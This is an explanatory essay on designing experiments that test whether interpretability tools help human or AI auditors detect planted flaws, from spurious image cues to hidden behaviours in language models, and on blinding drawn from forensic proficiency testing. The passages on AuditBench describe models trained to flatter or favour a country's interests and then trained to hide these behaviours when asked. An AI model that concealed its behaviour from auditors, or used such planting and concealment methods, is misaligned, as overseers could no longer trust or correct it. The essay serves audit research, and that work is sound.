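A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies an answer in the training data but has no real connection to it, like the source tag on the horse pictures. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three such cues: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. Their models classified hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. For the tag, they pasted it onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a network on the altered dataset.

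A network may ignore a cue even if the training data reward using it, so the researchers measured reliance directly. They took images that lacked the cue and that the model did not assign to the cue's class. Then they added the cue and counted how many images changed to that class:

reliance score = P(model gives the cue's class with the cue added | model gave another class without it)

If a model assigns 200 X-rays without a tag to older age groups, and pasting in the tag changes 180 of those answers to "pre-puberty", its reliance score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for any cue. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three cues and every class, so they also confirmed that a model without the tag flaw hadn't picked up the stripes or the blur.

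A model that scores 0.4 belongs in neither the flawed nor the clean group, because an overseer could reasonably flag it or pass it. Experimenters can leave such models out or analyse them separately as hard cases. The thresholds are conventions, and a low score rules out only the cues that experimenters measured.

Cues in text need more care, because participants may notice them just by reading. In *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021) criticise an earlier set of film reviews in which the word "text" was inserted at random places in positive sentences and "video" in negative ones. The sentences no longer made grammatical sense, so a reader could find the cue without any explanation. Idahl and colleagues instead deleted every negative training example containing "movie", so the remaining sentences were all natural but "movie"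 appeared only in positive ones. The resulting model was right on 47.5% of test sentences containing "movie", which is no better than guessing and confirmed that it had learned the cue. A model trained on the full data should do much better on the same sentences.

Fewer than 3.3% of the sentences contained "movie", so a participant who sees the model's answers to 20 randomly chosen sentences has at most an even chance of seeing the cue. Many experimenters avoid this problem by showing only inputs where the flaw appears, but a real overseer wouldn't know which inputs those are. To find out whether an interpretability output helps in practice, experimenters should choose inputs by the same rule for flawed and clean models, and the rule shouldn't depend on knowing the flaw.

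### Hidden behaviours in language models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is constant flattery, and another is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted the behaviours in two ways:

- **Example conversations.** Another language model acted out the behaviour in 3,000 conversations, and Llama learned to imitate its replies. The researchers added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that Llama would behave normally the rest of the time.
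- **Synthetic documents.** Llama learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests of an AI system called PRISM-4, in which the system had shown the behaviour. When a prompt then told Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to hide it. Anthropic's open replication of a model with a hidden objective (2025) used a different method, preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where one is treated as better. The better answer in each pair was the one that served the hidden objective more.

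To confirm that a behaviour was present, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each model on 50 scenarios designed to bring it out. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10, and replies that scored 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. Every trained model showed its behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

That comparison doesn't show whether the model behaves this way only in the intended cases. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases in models that answer medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. They wrote two sets of case descriptions that differed only in whether the patient was a woman. A model with the planted bias should diagnose arthritis often when the patient is a woman and rarely otherwise. If it diagnoses arthritis in everybody, it is flawed, but the answer key describes a different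 flaw, so an overseer who described the real one would lose points.

A study can't show what an interpretability output adds if the flaw is obvious from ordinary use. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted harmless quirks in models, such as a habit of bringing up submarines in conversations about military matters. They checked how often the quirks appeared in unrelated replies, and the average was 0.14%. They also asked a language model to guess the quirks from ordinary replies. It did moderately well on some of the submarine models, so they left those out of their main results.

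AuditBench has no clean models. The original Llama was a reference for the checks, but the AI auditors always audited a model with a hidden behaviour. Researchers who want to count false alarms would have to add clean models, run each one through the scenarios for all 14 behaviours, and accept it only if it shows none of them more often than the original Llama.

### Harmless oddities in the clean models

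The original Llama would be a poor clean model, because planting a flaw also changes a model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) examined smaller AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents. None of the prompts were about PRISM-4, but 15.2% of the models' 18,584 replies mentioned it or its fictional maker. In a sample of the replies that did, 41% had nothing to do with the question. If the clean models had not been trained on such documents, an overseer could get a perfect score by flagging every model that mentions PRISM-4, without identifying any flaws.

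A developer of AuditBench replied that the main results came from the larger Llama models. The developer added that the smaller models had an unusual training format, which probably explained the broken reasoning that Arcadia Alignment had also found. That is a reasonable explanation for the broken reasoning, but it doesn't explain the leaked documents. Another group replied that a tool for finding such leaks had raised an AI auditor's average success on AuditBench to 73%, higher than with any other tool.

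The remedy is to give clean models harmless oddities through the same kind of training that gives flawed models their flaws. For a language model, this could mean training on 40,000 documents in which PRISM-4 has a harmless habit, such as recommending Italian food.

Casper and colleagues used a technique on image networks that also works for this purpose. Some of their trojans affected only one class of image. A strawberry patch, for instance, made the network label red wolves as geese but didn't change its answers for other animals. They did this by matching each relabelled wolf picture with a picture of something else that had the same patch and its correct label. Experimenters could make a clean network by pasting the strawberry into many training images without changing any labels. The network would get as much training on strawberries as the flawed one, and feature visualisations might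 show them, but a strawberry wouldn't change its answers. Similarly, a clean X-ray model could be trained on images in which the hospital tag appears equally often at every age. In both cases, the experimenters should confirm that adding the feature doesn't change the model's answers.

Clean models of this kind are especially useful for testing attribution maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps tended to make a model appear to rely on a cue in the image even when the model ignored it. An overseer who sees a tag highlighted on a clean model's map may well raise a false alarm, but this can happen only if some of the images shown for clean models contain tags.

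Flawed models need harmless oddities, just as clean models do. Otherwise participants may learn that a harmless oddity is a sign of a clean model. One way to prevent this is to give every model, say, three oddities. In a clean model all three are harmless, and in a flawed model one of them is the planted flaw. Participants then can't identify the flawed models from the presence or number of oddities.

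### Flaws that nobody planted

Both the flawed and the clean models inherit the base model's own faults. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an AI auditor might report a real problem that isn't in the answer key.

Suppose the base model flatters its users and the experimenters don't know it. An overseer using good feature labels notices the flattery in a clean model and flags the model. This counts as a false alarm, although the overseer is right. If the same overseer flags a model with a planted political loyalty because of its flattery, this counts as a hit, but for the wrong reason. Better labels would lead overseers to flag more clean models as well as more flawed ones, so the labels would seem to make overseers more suspicious but no better at telling the two kinds of model apart.

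No one can guarantee that a model has no flaws, so "clean" can only mean free of the flaws on a stated list. Participants should see the kinds of flaw on that list, along with any known quirks of the base model that don't count. If several participants report the same unlisted flaw, the experimenters can test for it as they would for a planted one and correct the answer key if the test confirms it. They should set the rule for such corrections before they collect data and apply it in every condition. Otherwise, they could make a favoured tool look better by counting its false alarms as real flaws.

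### Do planted flaws resemble real ones?

The main objection to planted flaws is that they may be much easier to find than real ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 language models after narrow fine-tuning, or extra training on a single subject. They fed each model 10,000 unrelated texts from the web and compared its internal activity on the first few words with the original model's. The average difference, when translated into words, revealed the subject of the training. For one model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "culinary". An AI auditor with this information identified the broad subject more than twice as well as auditors that could only question the models, and specific details over 30 times as well.

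Cloud and Slocum (2025) suggest in *narrow finetuning is different* that this happens because, when all the new examples concern one subject, nothing in the training discourages the model from representing that subject everywhere. Slocum had tried to build test models for audits by planting false facts, but the audits were too easy because the models mentioned the facts in barely related conversations. Ordinary training covers many subjects at once and may leave no such trace. Casper and colleagues describe trojans as unusually strongly learned, which raises a similar worry. An accidental flaw may be more like the fork trojan, which worked less than a third of the time, than the smiley trojan, which worked 96% of the time.

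Planting can make flaws harder to find as well as easier, so a tool that doesn't help with planted flaws might still help with naturally occurring ones. Wang and colleagues re-examined 80 published models that had each learned a hidden decision rule, and found that the models' conversational ability had fallen to about 86% of the base model's. When the researchers planted the same rules again by preference training, the models regained much of the lost ability. The more a model regained, the better an AI agent could work out its rule with the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into words. The original training had apparently damaged the models in a way that made the logit lens look less useful than it is.

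Szablewski and colleagues show how much the planting method can affect detection. They planted each quirk in several ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. The oracles' answers led to the right quirk in 41% of tests on models trained directly, and in 16% of tests on models that had picked up the quirk by imitating an already flawed model. The ranking of the other training methods by difficulty changed from one quirk to the next. A result from a single planting method may therefore mostly reflect that method.

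Defenders of planted flaws reply that nobody knows which flaws an ordinary model has, as Casper and colleagues argue in the case of trojans. Cloud and Slocum add that some models in use have been narrowly fine-tuned, for example by customers who adapt a company's model for their own use.

The reply is convincing for comparisons, because if people with and without a tool judge the same models, the flaws are equally artificial for both groups. But the reply doesn't justify quoting the hit rate as an estimate of how many real flaws people would catch. The tool's advantage may also shrink or grow with other kinds of flaw, which is a reason to vary the flaws.

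The simplest way to do so is to plant each flaw by several methods and report the results for each. Diluting the training data with unrelated examples is a less certain remedy. Minder and colleagues found that it removed most of the readable trace, although some models then failed to learn the flaw properly. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons with activation oracles, in which dilution made the quirk harder to detect in two, easier in two and made no real difference in four. Wang and colleagues advise against adding ordinary conversations arbitrarily. They recommend preference training, followed by an average of the flawed model's weights and the original ones:

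merged weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

The model keeps the whole flaw at q = 1 and returns to the original model at q = 0. Values in between are meant to keep the behaviour while undoing some of the damage. They could also produce flaws that range from easy to hard to detect, as long as experimenters measure the flaw's strength at each value. Experimenters should report results for strong and weak flaws separately, because a tool that helps only with glaring flaws is much less useful than its average result implies.

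A study can also include some naturally occurring flaws, such as the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag. Adebayo and colleagues mention another, a hip-fracture detector that relied on the type of scanner. Experimenters can verify such a flaw with the same reliance score, by adding the cue to images and counting how many answers change. To make the clean counterpart, they can remove the cue from the training data, retrain the model and check that the score falls below 0.1. However, somebody had to find each known natural flaw, in the horse classifier's case with a heat map. A test made up entirely of such flaws would favour the tools used to find them, so natural flaws work better as a check on results from planted flaws than as a replacement.

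### Comparison conditions

After preparing the models, the experimenters have to decide what to give participants who don't get the interpretability output, because that choice determines what the result can show.

| Comparison condition | What participants get | Claim supported if the output does better |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | The model's answers to a few inputs | Having the output is better than not having it |
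| Placebo explanation | Something that looks like the output but carries no information about the model | The content of the output helps, beyond having something to look at |
| Plain examples | Many inputs with the model's answers, well arranged | The output reveals something that watching the model doesn't |
| Rival tool, equal time | Another interpretability method | The output is the better use of an overseer's time |

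One comparison condition gives people an ideal explanation, which states exactly what is wrong with the model. Real outputs should help them less, and the difference shows how much those outputs could improve.

#### Placebo explanations

A comparison with no tool is easy to run, but it can't separate the effect of the information in a heat map from the effect of looking at the model for longer. Comparing the results with guessing isn't enough either. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people which of two models would predict Airbnb listing prices more accurately. Participants saw bar charts that were supposed to show how much each feature counted, but one group's bars were random.

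People with random bars should have been right half the time, and in one version of the task they were (49.5%). In a second version, where the models used eight more features of the listings, they were right 60.2% of the time. The researchers suspect that participants picked whichever model had the smaller error on the example they saw, which was the right answer for five of the ten examples in the first version and six of the ten in the second. In the second version, people with charts from SHAP, a popular attribution method, were right 69.5% of the time, almost 20 points better than guessing but only about 9 points better than people with random bars. People who saw the weights of a simple model called ridge regression were right 46.7% of the time, less often than people with random bars.

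Experimenters could use an edge detector to make placebo heat maps, since its pictures don't depend on the model. For feature labels, they could shuffle the labels among the features. But a placebo can also do harm. If shuffled labels lead people to look for flaws that don't exist, real labels may help more than the placebo and still be no better than having no tool. A study with a placebo therefore also needs a group without any tool.

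#### Plain examples and the Two4Two studies

Real overseers can nearly always try a model out, so an interpretability output should reveal more than the model's answers do. Theoretical results give reason to doubt that it always will. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that a large family of attribution methods, including SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. They add that once the task is clearly defined, running the model many times can work better than many complex methods.

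Two4Two (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) is a set of tools for testing whether interpretability outputs help people find a model's flaws. It generates pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are made of eight blocks and differ in the position of their legs. The animals are imaginary because people bring knowledge of real ones to the task. In an earlier study with natural photographs, some participants reasoned about horse-riding equipment. Experimenters can separately control the background and the animals' colour, shape and posture, and can make any of these a clue to the species. In a first test, 30 people looked at pictures sorted by the model's answers, and 43% noticed that the model used colour, so people could find the flaw but a better tool could raise that share.

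In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) used a model that relied on leg position, colour and block shape, which they established by changing one attribute of a picture at a time. Changing the block shape reversed the model's answer in 3.9% of cases, and changing the background, which should have been irrelevant, did so in 2.6%. The rates are similar, but changing the shape pushed the answers in a fairly consistent direction, while changing the background pushed them at random. An answer key based only on the number of reversals could have listed the background as a flaw.

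The researchers then recruited 240 people and kept 192 after excluding those who had misunderstood the task. Participants said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. The researchers didn't ask them whether to deploy it, because people in pilot studies had approved models they knew were biased. One group saw a plain grid of pictures arranged by the model's answer and its certainty. Another saw counterfactuals, generated pictures of how an animal would have to change for the model to change its answer. A third saw concepts, groups of pictures with highlighted regions that correspond to a pattern in the model's activity. All three groups saw the same number of pictures.

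| Correct answers | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position (relevant) | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All attributes | 81% | 85% | 32% |

People shown concepts did worse than guessing. Counterfactuals did not differ significantly from the plain grid overall, but they helped people find the colour bias, and they would have looked clearly successful if participants had been asked only about relevant attributes. However, the generated pictures also had slight changes in the background, which was irrelevant, and some participants took these as evidence that the background mattered.

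The previous section's scoring can be applied here by treating "relevant" as a flag. With the grid, the hit rate averaged 79% across attributes and the false-alarm rate 17%, which gives a d' of about 1.8 and a c of +0.07. With counterfactuals, the rates were 91% and 25%, which gives a d' of about 2.0 and a c of −0.33. These figures are rough because they pool people and attributes, but they suggest that counterfactuals mainly made people more willing to call an attribute relevant.

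#### Rival tools and ideal explanations

A comparison between two tools is fair only if participants can spend the same effort on each. Sheshadri and colleagues let their AI auditor write 25,000 tokens (word pieces) in every condition, but didn't count the tools' output. That may be reasonable for an AI auditor, but reading is a large part of the work for people, so the time limit should include it. A tool whose output takes ten minutes to read then has to help more than ten extra minutes of trying out the model. Both groups should also have equal training in their tool.

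Experimenters make an ideal explanation from their knowledge of the planted flaw. Adebayo and colleagues define the correct attribution map for a model with a spurious cue as one that highlights only the cue. They used it to score real maps by computer, but experimenters could also show it to participants. For a language model, the ideal explanation might be a sentence describing the hidden behaviour. Clean models need ideal explanations in the same format, such as a map that highlights the bones in an X-ray. Otherwise, participants could tell flawed models from clean ones by whether there was an explanation.

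The ideal condition helps to explain a disappointing result. Suppose the average d' is 1.0 with placebo maps, 1.3 with real maps and 2.6 with ideal maps. Real maps then provide less than a fifth of the benefit of ideal ones, so better maps are worth working on. If the average with ideal maps were also only 1.3, improving the maps would be pointless. Participants would be seeing the correct explanation and still reaching the wrong verdict, so the experimenters should look for the problem in the instructions, the participants' training or the use of heat maps for this kind of flaw.

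## Blinding participants, test-givers and scorers

Even with well-prepared models, a study can give a false result if someone involved knows something they shouldn't. A participant who learns which models are flawed can score perfectly without looking at the heat maps. A scorer who hopes the heat maps help may score vague answers generously. Experimenters can hide four pieces of information, and each needs its own precautions.

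| Information to hide | What happens if it leaks | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are flawed | Participants pick up hints about the right verdict | Keep the answer key from the people who run the sessions too |
| What kind of flaw to look for | Participants check for one known flaw instead of searching | Describe flaws broadly and vary them |
| That a test is under way | Participants work more carefully than usual | Slip test models into ordinary review work |
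| Which condition a scorer is marking | Scorers favour the answers they expect to be better | Remove signs of the condition from the answers |

### Which models are flawed

A test-giver who knows the answer key can give participants hints without meaning to, so keeping the key from participants is not enough. In a single-blind test only the participants lack the key, and in a double-blind test the test-givers lack it too.

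*Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) describes a single-blind test of 56 teams of a working dog and its handler. Two evaluators attended every search and knew where the explosives were. The researchers acknowledge that the evaluators may have unintentionally given the handlers clues, which the handlers could have passed on to their dogs. After every alert, the evaluators also told the team whether the alert was correct. At one of the three locations, teams found one type of explosive in 8% of cases on the first day and 50% on the second. The dogs may have learned an unfamiliar smell, the handlers may have become less nervous, or the feedback may have taught the teams what this test was like. At another location, the detection rate for a different explosive fell from 92% on the first day to 35% on the second.

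The same leaks can occur in an interpretability study. A file name may contain the word "trojan", or a researcher may hesitate when a participant is about to judge a flawed model sound. Random codes for the models and fixed written instructions prevent most of these leaks. Whoever planted the flaws should not meet the participants. Each participant should see the models in a different random order, so that nobody can pass on useful tips, and should get no feedback until the end.

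The dog study is also a good example of testing a person and an instrument together. The dog may miss an explosive or alert when there is none, and the handler may misread a correct alert, much as an overseer may misread an accurate heat map. Because the handler announces the verdict, the results show how well the pair performed but not which of them caused an error. That is acceptable if the study is meant to test whether the combination works.

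None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day met the certification standard, which requires alerts to 90% of the explosives and a false-alarm rate below 10%. The best team alerted to 88% of the explosives and had a false-alarm rate of 6%. By the formulas for yes/no verdicts, its sensitivity (d') was about 2.73, compared with 2.56 for a team at the two limits. Apparently, this team could distinguish explosives from other things well enough to pass but failed because it was slightly too reluctant to alert. The teams at the location with the most correct alerts also gave the most false ones. Karpinsky and colleagues suspect that these teams had a lower threshold for alerting rather than a better ability to detect explosives.

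Background information can also influence a verdict, an effect that forensic scientists call contextual bias. Albright, Baltimore and colleagues (2023), in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, give the example of a fingerprint examiner who sees photographs of mutilated murder victims and unconsciously lowers the threshold for declaring a match. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, describe a more direct hint that firearms examiners get when a US ballistics database finds a possible link between two crimes. They read in the database's output that the lead needs confirming. An overseer might get a similar hint from a note that customers have complained about a model.

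Some crime laboratories now withhold information that examiners don't need for the comparison. Context does sometimes make verdicts more accurate, which is a common objection to withholding it, and complaints are real evidence that a model has a problem. But if the overseer lets the complaints influence the reading of a heat map, and a manager then weighs that verdict alongside the complaints, the complaints count twice. Albright and colleagues also cite modelling work in which irrelevant information lowered thresholds and so markedly raised the risk of convicting an innocent person. In an experiment, the safest rule is to give everyone the same background information and make it equally alarming for flawed and clean models.

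### What kind of flaw to look for

An overseer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag only has to check the tag, but one without that suspicion first has to notice the tag among everything else in the images and realise that it matters. Adebayo and colleagues ran an experiment with 200 people to test how much difference the suspicion makes. About half had trained a machine learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

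The participants judged models that classify dog breeds, some of which relied on a planted spurious cue. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups and told one group about possible spurious cues. They tested three kinds of interpretability output and a control condition with only the models' answers:

- **SmoothGrad** is an attribution map. It averages the maps for many copies of an image, each with a little random noise added, to give a cleaner picture.
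- **TCAV** gives concept scores, such as the one for stripes in pictures of zebras.
- **Influence functions** rank the training images by how much each one affected the model's performance on a given image.

Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons. The table shows the median ratings and adds the difference between clean and flawed models. An asterisk marks a result that Adebayo and colleagues report as statistically significant.

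| Output | Uninformed: clean | Uninformed: flawed | Difference | Informed: clean | Informed: flawed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 1 | 4* | 3 | 1 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 1 | 3 | 2* | 1 |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3* | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Answers only (control) | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | −1 |

Adebayo and colleagues report that uninformed participants never conclusively rejected the flawed models, whichever output they saw, and that informed participants did so only when they saw TCAV output. They take this as a serious warning about using such methods to find unknown flaws.

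The results look somewhat more favorable under signal detection theory, which compares flawed models with clean ones within each condition. Uninformed participants with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave flawed models a median rating of 3, one point lower than clean ones, while the control group rated both at 4. The two methods may therefore have helped people who didn't know what to look for, although a 3 is still only lukewarm. Influence functions lowered the ratings of flawed and clean models alike, as would happen if participants became more suspicious in general.

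Informed participants may have succeeded with TCAV mainly because knowing about possible cues made them more willing to reject a model. Their median rating for flawed models was 2, in the "reject" half of the scale, against 3 for uninformed participants. But their rating for clean models was also one point lower, so the difference between flawed and clean models was the same in both groups.

Medians aren't conclusive here, because on a five-point scale a median can move by a whole point when only a few people change their answers. Informed participants in the control condition rated flawed models above clean ones, which may well be due to chance. The significance tests that Adebayo and colleagues describe compare the outputs with each other and with the control, but they don't test whether the gap in ratings between clean and flawed models was wider with one output than with another. An ROC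 curve for each condition would show this, and the ratings needed to draw the curves already exist.

#### The false-alarm measure and a reply

Adebayo and colleagues used a computer measure to show that attribution maps can highlight a cue the model ignores. They added a cue to an image, drew one map for a clean model and another for a flawed model, and computed how similar the two maps were. On their scale, 0.5 to 0.7 means moderate similarity, and two random images score far below 0.1. With the hospital tag as the cue, average scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.73 across four attribution methods and three datasets.

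In a second version of the measure, they compared the clean model's map with one that highlights only the tag, the ideal map for a flawed model. For SmoothGrad on the dog images, the clean model's map scored 0.73, almost as high as the flawed model's 0.76. TCAV was less prone to this problem in their tests.

Knowing what to look for doesn't always help either. When the cue was a blurred background, even the flawed models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 for similarity to the ideal map.

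Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. In a simple artificial task, they scored perfect heat maps and purely random ones with the false-alarm measure. The perfect maps got 0.990 and the random maps 0.996, so the measure could not identify useless maps. It also uses different units for different kinds of output, so heat maps can't be compared with concept scores. Their objection casts some doubt on the 0.73 and 0.76 above, which may be high for reasons unrelated to the tag.

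Their alternative replaces the human overseer with a trained classifier. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind, and it then predicted from a single explanation whether one of the remaining models was flawed. An accuracy of 50% would mean the explanations contained no information the classifier could use.

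With heat maps, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second set, it did almost as well when the images lacked the cue and belonged to a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues say a person would see no obvious sign of the flaw in those maps. They conclude that the explanations contain plenty of information about unknown flaws, but often in a form people can't perceive.

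This result counts against the claim that the outputs are uninformative, but it doesn't show that they help people. The classifier also wasn't blind to the kind of flaw, since it had learned from 70 labelled models with the flaw it later had to detect. An overseer examining one unfamiliar model has no such training. The result does suggest a risk for human studies. If participants learn after each verdict whether they were right, they may pick up subtle signs of one flaw, and their scores will then overstate how well they would find a new one.

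#### Instructions that don't give the flaw away

Participants still need to know what counts as a flaw. The instructions for a dog classifier could explain that a model is unfit if its answers depend on something other than the dog, without mentioning tags, stripes or blur. Participants who have found one hospital tag will look for tags in every later model, so each person should see several different flaws. If participants need a precise list of flaws, the experimenters can mix the planted flaws with plausible ones that none of the models have.

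The output itself can also give away the flaw. A person chooses which concepts TCAV tests, and a chart with bars for "floppy ears", "coat colour" and "hospital tag" would lead participants to suspect the tag. The list should therefore be the same for every model and come from someone who doesn't know the answer key. A study can also include informed and uninformed groups, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to test both whether an output helps people confirm a suspicion and whether it helps them find a flaw they didn't already suspect.

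### That a test is under way

Forensic examiners have to take regular proficiency tests, and nearly all of these are declared, meaning that examiners know they are being tested. Declared tests probably overstate accuracy. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure a test sample several times and report the average, although they would measure an ordinary sample once. There are also anecdotal reports of laboratories suspending other work to concentrate on a test.

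Declared tests also tend to be easy. Scurich and Albright report that error rates on a leading company's firearms tests are generally 1% or less, and that the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make tests easier. In *How do latent print examiners perceive proficiency testing?* (Kelley, Gardner and colleagues, 2020), surveyed fingerprint examiners said the test items most like real casework were also the hardest. Gardner (2019) writes in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* that examiners may behave differently in tests and in casework.

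Direct comparisons of declared and blind testing are rare. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, cite a 1977 national study in which laboratories received both kinds of samples. The laboratories had more misses and more false alarms on the blind samples.

Knowing about a test can also make people less accurate. In 2023, the same company sent out a test in which examiners compared four bullets with a bullet from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was an easy case, but 19% of the answers for the other three were false matches. Some examiners later said they had assumed the test must contain a match. Participants in an interpretability study could make the same mistake if the instructions suggest that every set contains a flawed model.

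#### Made-up cases in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which serves the city's police, has run blind tests since 2015. Its quality division, which is separate from the laboratory sections, makes up cases that look real. Hundl and colleagues write that the staff generate a false name for the suspect, choose a street address from an online map, and get a case number from the police records system. For a fingerprint case, volunteers press and twist their fingers on a clean surface, and the staff lift the prints with powder and tape onto a standard police card. The volunteers' prints are already in the local fingerprint database under false names.

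The request for analysis names a real police officer, with the officer's consent. The quality division tells the officer about each fake case so that the officer won't be confused and give the test away if an analyst phones with a question.

Analysts recognised 51 (about 6%) of the 901 fake cases that the laboratory completed by the end of 2018. The handwriting on some forms was too neat, so the staff started writing more messily or with the wrong hand. One examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. Another noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. Analysts who correctly identify a fake case get a gift card for a coffee chain, and those who wrongly suspect a real case pay one dollar. They also have to explain what made them suspicious, which helps the staff improve the next fake case.

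The laboratory rated all 901 results as satisfactory, but its standard was generous. When an examiner searched the fingerprint database and reported no match, the laboratory counted the result as satisfactory as long as the database had not listed the right person. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports no wrong matches or wrong exclusions in 51 blind cases in the firearms section. However, examiners gave an inconclusive answer in 40% of comparisons that had a definite right answer, and the laboratory counted these as satisfactory too.

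Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, scored the fingerprint results more strictly, using 144 blind cases containing 376 prints. Examiners never attributed a print to the wrong person, but according to CSAFE's summary of the same name, they reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the right person was in the database. For good prints, 68% of conclusions were correct, compared with 31% for the worst prints.

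Most of the misses began with the software search, which listed the true source only 41.7% of the time when it was in the database. When the search did list the right person, examiners missed them only twice. Declared tests in which examiners only compare two prints would not reveal this weakness, because they leave out the search. Gardner told CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, that blind programmes can test the entire system, including the database.

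Dividing blame the same way would be useful in tests of interpretability tools. When an overseer passes a model with a planted flaw, the failure is the overseer's if a feature label described the flaw and the tool's if no label did. Experimenters can tell which happened if they save exactly what each participant saw.

Blind tests can also reveal failures unrelated to judgment. In one Houston drugs case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box asking for a fingerprint examination, and the laboratory then added a third check. A busy overseer might likewise never open the heat maps, but a participant in an experiment almost certainly will, because the experimenter has provided them.

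People who volunteer for an experiment know that they are in one, so people can be tested without knowing it only during real review work. A declared experiment can still compare tools fairly, since both groups know the same amount about the test. But the hit rate and the benefit of the tool may not carry over to real reviews. If people examine every heat map carefully only because someone is watching, the tool will look more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

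### Which condition a scorer is marking

Written descriptions of flaws need a human scorer, unlike yes/no verdicts and ratings. For example, a participant might write that a model "seems to react to the corner of the picture" when the planted flaw is a source tag in the lower left corner. A scorer who knows that this participant had heat maps might count the answer as correct, but call the same answer too vague if it came from someone without them. A few such decisions could make heat maps appear to help when they don't.

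Forensic laboratories have a similar problem when a second examiner checks the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright cite a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner didn't know the first one's conclusion. The effect was stronger when the first examiner had higher professional status. The study shows that many of the non-blind checks were not independent, but it doesn't show that the blind checks were more accurate, because the right answers were unknown. Blind checking can catch real errors. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that an independent second examination would contradict 81% of missed fingerprint matches.

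Scorers should therefore receive the answers in random order without any mention of the condition. Answers can still reveal the condition, because participants often write things like "the red area on the map". Someone who won't be scoring can replace such phrases with neutral ones, such as "the output", and add similar neutral phrases to some answers from the group without a tool. After scoring, the scorers can guess which condition each answer came from. If they guess much better than chance, the blinding has failed, and the study should report that.

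Researchers can also hide the right answer from the scorers. The scorers get a list of all the flaws in the study and decide which one, if any, each participant's description refers to. A computer then compares their choice with the answer key. A scorer who doesn't know whether the model had a source tag or a striped pattern can't stretch a vague description to fit the right answer. Two people should score each answer without seeing each other's decisions, and a third can settle disagreements under the same conditions.

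The analyst can also work blind. If the conditions appear in the data only as "A" and "B", the analyst can't, even unconsciously, choose exclusions or corrections that favour the tool.

### Seeding flawed models into real review work

An organisation that regularly reviews models before release could copy the Houston programme to find out whether an interpretability tool helps reviewers in their normal work, when they don't know that a particular model is a test.

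1. **Set up an independent group.** A few people outside the review team build the test models and keep the answer key. They report to senior management, as Houston's quality division does.
2. **Study ordinary submissions.** The group notes the usual file formats, documentation, test scores and gaps in the paperwork. A test model with unusually complete notes could be as conspicuous as neat handwriting on a police form.
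3. **Prepare flawed and clean test models.** Ordinary submissions can't serve as the clean models, because nobody knows for certain which of them lack flaws.
4. **Submit the models through the usual route.** A colleague who has agreed to take part acts as the submitter. A coordinator should stand between submitters and reviewers. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes such case managers as a precondition for blind testing.
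5. **Assign the tool at random.** Chance decides which reviews include the interpretability output. This has to apply to real and test models alike, since reviewers would otherwise learn that a missing tool means a test.
6. **Record the whole review.** The group saves what the output displayed, whether the reviewer opened it, how long the review took, and the verdict with its reasons.
7. **Collect suspicions.** Reviewers who think that a model is a test report this privately after giving their verdict. The group analyses the results with and without these cases.
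8. **Stop test models before release.** The release system automatically rejects every model on the group's list.

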